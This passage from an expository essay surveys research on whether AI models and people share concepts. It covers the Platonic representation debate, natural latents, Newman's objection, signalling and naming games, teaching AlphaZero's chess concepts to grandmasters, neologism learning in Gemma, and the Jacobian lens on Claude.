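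Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large networks can look alike by chance. One reason is the length of their embeddings. Take two unrelated networks whose embeddings have d₁ and d₂ numbers, each with a variance of 1, and calculate the covariance of every number in one with every number in the other over n items. The covariances should all be zero, but in a finite sample each misses by a little, and their squares add up to an average of

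d₁ × d₂ / (n − 1)

With 1,001 items, this total is 10 for embeddings of 100 numbers and 1,000 for embeddings of 1,000 numbers. Common similarity scores scale the total down, but the score expected by chance still grows with the length of the embeddings. By contrast, two sets of k nearest neighbours share an expected fraction of k/(n − 1) by chance, whatever the length.

The other reason is the number of layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

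To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and recalculated the highest score. This gave them a threshold, c, that scores for unrelated items rarely exceed. They replaced any score s above the threshold with (s − c)/(1 − c), and any lower score with 0. If c is 0.2, for example, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.125. After this correction, scores on measures that compare all the items at once largely stopped rising with size. The agreement on nearest neighbours remained, although the networks did not agree on how far away those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on which items are near each other.

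To explain this pattern, Bangachev and colleagues propose a model in which an embedding is roughly a sum of directions for the item's attributes. Lemons and limes share attributes such as being sour and growing on trees, so any good network will place them close together. But networks differ in how much weight they give each attribute, and therefore in how far apart they place the two fruits.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues objected that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once by comparing local lists of neighbours with global measures of distance. They tested a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Networks increasingly agreed on these links as they became more capable, even after the correction. The trend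 weakened when the researchers also required the lengths of the links to agree, and the same happened with nearest neighbours. They argue that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on exact distances.

*From Plato to Aristotle*, an October reply by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), weakens the evidence for global agreement. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these local links made up about 88 percent of those that image and language networks shared. The remaining shared links were more numerous than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that their number increased with size.

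Shi and colleagues also question whether global convergence disappears. They argue that correcting the highest score over all layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers and prepared the data as the original study did, the trend kept its direction. They conclude that the question remains open.

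Their main point is that the studies test claims of different strength. Two networks that agree on all distances must also agree on the nearest neighbours, but they can agree on the nearest neighbours and still disagree on distances. For example, squaring the distances 1, 2 and 2.5 gives 1, 4 and 6.25, which changes how far apart the animals are without changing which is closest to which. Koepke and colleagues had reported in 2026 that when a fixed number of neighbours is compared, the overlap falls sharply in larger collections. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to scale, since the ten nearest neighbours of a dog photograph might include cats in a small collection but only similar dogs in a huge one.

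Agreement on neighbours could sometimes be enough for translation. In the example with three animals, dogs are closest to cats, cats to dogs, and horses to dogs, and only one pairing with X, Y and Z preserves this. For the six hues, knowing each hue's two neighbours still leaves 12 possible pairings. But the researchers who studied convergence already knew which caption belonged to which picture. They measured how well the arrangements agreed and did not try to find a pairing.

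*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and found broad support for the idea that brains and language models share some structure. Most of these studies used known pairs of model states and brain recordings to learn how to predict one from the other, so they did not translate by structure alone. Larger models usually predicted brain activity better, but this advantage shrank or reversed in one study that controlled for the length of the embeddings. Gröger and colleagues found the same problem in comparisons between networks.

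### A condition that guarantees translation

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a condition that guarantees that one learner's concept has a counterpart among another's. The condition depends on what the two learners predict about the world rather than on distances between their concepts.

Suppose you can tell a bird's species from its song alone, and also from its feathers alone. A machine has learned to make the same predictions about songs and feathers, but instead of species it uses a variable of its own, W. This variable accounts for every connection between the two. Once you know W, hearing the song gives you no further information about the feathers. It follows that W determines the species, V:

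1. For any given value w of W, the song and the feathers are independent, so whatever you read off the song is independent of whatever you read off the feathers.
2. You can read V off either one, so V is independent of itself, and P(V = v | w) = P(V = v | w)² for every species v.
3. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so V has just one possible value once W is known.

Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. The machine's variable, W, may contain more detail than the species, but each value of W still belongs to exactly one species. For example, if males both sing differently and have brighter feathers, W must also carry information about sex.

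Wentworth and Lorell call a variable a natural latent if it can be read off either of the two parts and makes them independent once it is known. If both learners use natural latents for the same two parts, each learner's variable determines the other's, so translation works in both directions. Wentworth and Lorell also show that translation can be guaranteed only for a concept that can be read off either part. The machine could use the song itself as its variable, because once the song is known, the feathers provide no more information about it. A concept guaranteed to be a function of the machine's variable must therefore be a function of the song and, by the same reasoning, of the feathers.

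Real songs and feathers sometimes mislead, so the result would be of little use if it required perfection. The approximate version measures uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit. Suppose that at most ε bits of uncertainty about the species remain after hearing the song, and likewise after seeing the feathers. Suppose also that, given W, the song and feathers still carry at most δ bits of information about each other. The uncertainty about the species given W is then at most

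δ + 2ε

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias could be anything from always tails to always heads. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The two batches nearly always have the same majority side, and given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first batch's majority side is 0.058 bits. The tosses are independent once the bias is known, so δ is 0 and the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the first batch's majority side to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

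The theorem requires the two learners to divide the world into the same two parts and to make the same predictions about them. People and language models meet these conditions imperfectly at best. Many everyday concepts may also fail the test, since people often cannot tell whether something is a kitchen utensil even when they see all of it. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the learners would still have to find out which words stand for natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

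### Newman's objection

Pairing two learners' concepts correctly does not show what the concepts are about. Goldstone and Rogosky say this about their own program, which can pair Joan's concept of mushrooms with John's without connecting either to mushrooms. One might try to make that connection by matching a learner's concepts with the structure of the world itself.

The mathematician Max Newman raised an objection to this kind of idea in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know the physical world only through its structure, meaning how things are related and not what they are like in themselves. Newman replied that any collection of things can be given any structure, as long as it has the right number of members. For example, we could stipulate that a spoon and the Moon are 1 apart, the Moon and a bus ticket 2, and the spoon and the ticket 2.5. These things would then have the same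 structure as the concepts of cats, dogs and horses. So someone who claims only that the world contains things related in this way, without specifying the relation, is claiming little more than that it contains at least three things.

The matching studies largely avoid this objection because they compare relations the researchers chose in advance, such as people's ratings of how different two colours look. But the objection does count against the idea that a network's internal structure alone could determine what its states represent. Two networks may have learned the same structure, but we can't tell from this alone which things in the world have it.

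One reply is that not every list of pairs is a relation worth considering. The philosopher David Lewis argued in the 1980s that some properties and relations are more natural than others, and that an interpretation is better if it uses natural ones. Being the same species would count as natural, for example, but being 1 apart on an arbitrary list of spoons and moons would not. This rules out Newman's most arbitrary examples, but it requires an account of what makes a relation natural. It also does not help with symmetrical structures. All 12 pairings of the six hues use the same relation, so none is more natural than the others.

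Causal links can settle such cases. If we know that red things cause a particular state in the machine, only 2 of the 12 pairings remain, one the mirror image of the other. A second link, to any hue except the one opposite red, leaves only one pairing, which matches the other four hues without further links. Similarly, one correct pair helped Goldstone and Rogosky's program find others.

But causes alone may not determine what a state represents, as the example of the frog, the flies and the bees showed. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, a July reply to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that researchers also have to find out what the state does for the system, for example by tracing how other parts of the network use it and how it contributes to success or failure at a task.

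Links to the world can also make two concepts differ in meaning even when their structures match perfectly. In Putnam's story of H2O and XYZ, a program that compared only the structure of the two people's concepts would translate one person's "water" as the other's. If Putnam is right, this translation is wrong, and the program could not detect the mistake.

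## Can people and machines teach each other new concepts?

Matching two learners' concepts by structure alone can leave several pairings equally good. People rarely face this problem, because they use words with one another, see what happens and correct mistakes. The same method might let a person and a machine share a concept that only one of them had at the start.

### How two parties come to share a word

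In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis described a game that shows how a signal could acquire meaning without prior agreement. Suppose one player, the sender, can see whether a fruit is ripe. The other, the receiver, can't see the fruit but has to decide whether to pick it. The sender can say "zib" or "dak", which mean nothing at first. Both players win if the receiver picks a ripe fruit or leaves an unripe one, and otherwise both lose.

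Each player can follow one of four rules. If half the fruit is ripe, they win this often:

| Sender's rule | Pick on "zib", leave on "dak" | Leave on "zib", pick on "dak" | Always pick | Always leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Zib" for ripe, "dak" for unripe | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| "Dak" for ripe, "zib" for unripe | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "zib" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "dak" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

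A pair of rules is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own rule. Both pairs that win every time are equilibria, and Lewis called them signalling systems. They are equally good, so which word goes with ripe fruit depends on history. The players are also in equilibrium when the sender always says the same thing and the receiver always does the same thing, but this equilibrium is fragile. The sender loses nothing by starting to say "dak" for unripe fruit, and the receiver then does better by acting on the word. In a signalling system, by contrast, any change by one player makes both worse off.

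Players can get stuck more easily if one case is much more common. Suppose 90 percent of the fruit is ripe, so a receiver who picks every fruit wins 90 percent of the time. The sender starts saying "dak" for all the unripe fruit but also, by mistake, for one ripe fruit in eight. Slightly more than half the fruit that gets a "dak" is still ripe, so the receiver should keep picking everything.

Players who reach a signalling system share a rule for using "zib", but they may share little else. The receiver has never seen the fruit, and "zib" could equally well mean "this is ripe" or "pick this".

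The computer scientist Luc Steels studied naming games, in which robots develop words for objects they perceive through their own sensors. Suppose one robot measures redness with a camera and another measures softness with a finger. The first picks the reddest of several tomatoes and says "zib", and the second guesses which tomato it means. If the guess is right, each robot strengthens its link between "zib" and the category it used, and weakens its links to competing words. If the guess is wrong, the first robot points at the tomato, and the second links "zib" to whatever makes that tomato feel different from the others.

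After many rounds, both robots could use "zib" for ripe tomatoes, although one goes by redness and the other by softness. This works because either sensor is enough to identify a ripe tomato, which is roughly the condition for a natural latent. But blackberries are red before they ripen, so if the robots moved on to them, the first would say "zib" for hard red ones and the second for soft black ones. They would have to play more rounds to discover the difference and settle on a common use again.

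### Checking and repairing understanding

People can often discover such a difference by talking. The psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues argued that saying something is only half of a contribution to a conversation. The listener also has to give some evidence, such as a nod or a relevant reply, of having understood it well enough for the current purpose. An irrelevant reply reveals a misunderstanding. If a woman asks a man where she can get hold of him and he answers that he is ticklish, she will rephrase the question.

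Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had pairs of people identify shapes that were hard to describe. One speaker first compared a shape to a person ice skating with both arms out in front. By the sixth round, the speaker called it "the ice skater". The partners had agreed on a way of seeing the shape as well as a name for it, so a newcomer might not have known which shape they meant.

A relevant reply is weaker evidence of understanding from a language model than from a person, because training on text directly rewards relevant replies. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could answer "Cool idea, great job!" without understanding anything about coconut catapults. Someone who has just explained a new term to a chatbot will therefore learn more by asking it to apply the term to a hard case than by asking whether it has understood.

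### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became better than any human player. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many of its internal representations nevertheless correspond to human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that the program has and people lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

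AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, which selects one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that if a concept accounts for the choice of a line, the network's activity should show more of that concept along it. They therefore looked for a vector whose dot product with the activity is higher at every step of the selected line than at the same step of a rejected one. Among the vectors that met this condition, they chose one with mostly zero entries, to leave out irrelevant information.

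Suppose a layer has three units. Its activity is (2, 5, 1) and then (4, 3, 1) along the preferred line, and (1, 6, 1) and then (2, 2, 1) along the rejected line. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives 2 and 4 for the preferred line but only 1 and 2 for the rejected one. Only the first unit separates the lines by itself, because the second is higher in the rejected line at the first step but lower at the next, and the third is the same in both. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the program searches instead for a vector with lower values along the preferred line.

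Many vectors found this way represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues first tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students improved much more when trained on these positions than on random ones from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

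The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers extracted the main directions in the network's activity for AlphaZero's games and, separately, for grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed its vector more accurately than an equal number of human ones, however many were used. This removed another 27.1 percent, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates remained. The test does not prove that nobody knows the concept, since a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in games.

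All four grandmasters had held world championship titles. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
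| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead. If the pawn had not moved, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions and two of four afterwards.

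It is unclear how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But with these counts, the usual formula for 13 independent concepts gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than they suggest. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who practised on other difficult puzzles. The players may have learned to look for strange moves in general, or the later puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and describe the study as a proof of concept.

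The grandmasters never learned which puzzles belonged to the same concept, and the researchers found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. If the players acquired new concepts, they had no names for them. Schut and colleagues note that a truly new concept may need a new word.

### A new word for a language model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, gave new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google, by adding tokens to its vocabulary and training only their embeddings. Suppose the new word is "florp" and is meant to stand for flattery. In each of the 2,100 training examples, a question was followed by "Give me a florp answer" and came with two replies, one flattering and one ordinary. Training adjusted the embedding to make the flattering reply more probable, both in absolute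 terms and relative to the ordinary one. None of the examples explained what "florp" meant.

The researchers then tested the word on 100 new questions and calculated

share of gap closed = (score with the new word − usual score) / (score of training replies − usual score)

Another model rated Gemma's usual replies 1.6 out of 10 for flattery and the training replies 8.5. With the new word, Gemma's replies closed 103 percent of that gap, so they were rated slightly more flattering than the training replies.

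Hewitt and colleagues also asked Gemma what each new word meant. To check the answer, they replaced the word in the request with Gemma's description or a synonym it had suggested, and measured how much of the gap this closed.

| What the new word stood for | New word | Gemma's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
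| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts tested | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma's descriptions mostly worked, although nobody had trained it to give them. But while Gemma followed the word for frequent use of "like" very well, its description of that word had only about a third of the effect. A model can therefore learn to respond to a word without being able to explain it well.

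Some of the synonyms worked even though English speakers would not have chosen them. For one-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. One tiramisu recipe consisted of three ingredients and the instruction "Repeat". The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model that had never encountered the new word. Its median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, but people could share this use of the word too, since they can learn it from a single sentence.

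Most of these experiments taught Gemma a concept that people already had. One new word came closer to naming a machine's concept. It stood for replies to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability, and Gemma learned it together with words for shorter answers and answers with more numbers. People can use the word to request such replies, but they can't learn from it what the replies have in common.

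The researchers also let Gemma read the new words but not produce them, so it could not use one to correct a person's mistake. Ordinary users cannot train an embedding during a conversation, though they can give examples. When the researchers put ten examples of a concept in the prompt instead of training a new word, Gemma did much worse, but the far stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well.

### What a model can put into words

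A model that describes a word badly may lack the information, or may have it in a form that it cannot report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied which internal states Anthropic's Claude models can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the model's activity for each token in its vocabulary. Shifting the activity in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later.

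Let h be the activity at one layer and one place in the text, and let h_final be the activity at the last layer, at the same place or a later one. The researchers measured how small changes in h affect h_final, and averaged the results over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Apart from a rescaling step, a token's score is u · (J h), where u is the vector the model uses to score that token as the next one. A state might lead to "soccer" in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt, so the averaging is needed to find states that make the model ready to use the word in many contexts.

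When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" scored high just before the answer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "rugby". This was somewhat expected, because the method selects directions for their effect on words. The directions also affected reasoning. To complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model had to identify the animal without naming it. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a larger test of such two-step questions, swapping directions produced the corresponding new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet.

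These directions make up a small part of what the model represents about a concept. Gurnee and colleagues obtained a vector for each concept by recording the model's activity after requests like "Tell me about soccer" and subtracting the average for other concepts. The part they could build from a few word directions accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. They then repeated the experiment in which the model names something it has thought of, swapping either this part or the rest by the same amount. Swapping the small part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the rest.

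The 93 percent figure describes variance, or how much the model's activity differs, so it does not show that 93 percent of the model's knowledge about soccer cannot be put into words. The same information can also exist in more than one form. In one experiment, the model continued a passage whose lines were about 46 characters long. It broke its own lines in roughly the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the breaks. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. The same swap then changed its answer to 65.

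So a model can use information that it isn't ready to report, and a question can make that information reportable. It is harder to tell whether a model also holds content that no question would make reportable. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that many important concepts do not. A model could contain an idea like AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre, or a category people have no word for, without the lens finding it. Adding one of Hewitt and colleagues' new words would not by itself let the lens find such a concept, because the lens measures effects on words the model can produce.

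### What a successful lesson shows

If a larger study with a control group confirmed that grandmasters can learn AlphaZero's concepts, the players and the program would use those concepts in the same way, at least in positions like those in the puzzles. People who think text alone cannot supply meaning would have little reason to object, because AlphaZero learned from the game itself rather than from descriptions of it. They could also accept much of what Gemma learned, because its new word refers to short answers, which are text, and a text-only model has direct access to those. A new word for a smell would be harder for them to accept, because the model would have only descriptions of the smell.

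If meaning lies in the relations among concepts, as some think, a grandmaster could choose the same move as AlphaZero without sharing its concept. The grandmaster might copy the bishop's detour, for example, without connecting it to the safety of Black's king. One could test this with a position in which the pawn's advance no longer weakens the king. If the player and AlphaZero both avoided the queen sacrifice there, that would be evidence that they linked the ideas in similar ways. Schut and colleagues have begun to study AlphaZero's side of this by measuring how its concepts relate to human ones. They found that the concept behind the bishop's detour is linked to gaining space and to recapturing pieces.

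Shared reference is easier to establish in chess than in most conversations, because the player and the program can consider the same position. In conversation, what a word refers to can differ from how it is used. Gemma offers "lack" as a synonym for a trained word, and "lack" then works as a request for brevity. If a model inherits reference from English speakers, "lack" still refers to an absence. The trained word has no history of use among English speakers, but on Mollo and Millière's account, its embedding could stand for brevity because training selected it for producing short answers.

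None of these tasks tests for shared experience. Locke's two people, whose colour experiences are swapped, could teach each other new colour words, and if the private language argument succeeds, those words would mean the same to both. A grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's ideas "not natural", but a program could teach the same idea without finding any move natural or strange. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the states Claude can report come with any experience.
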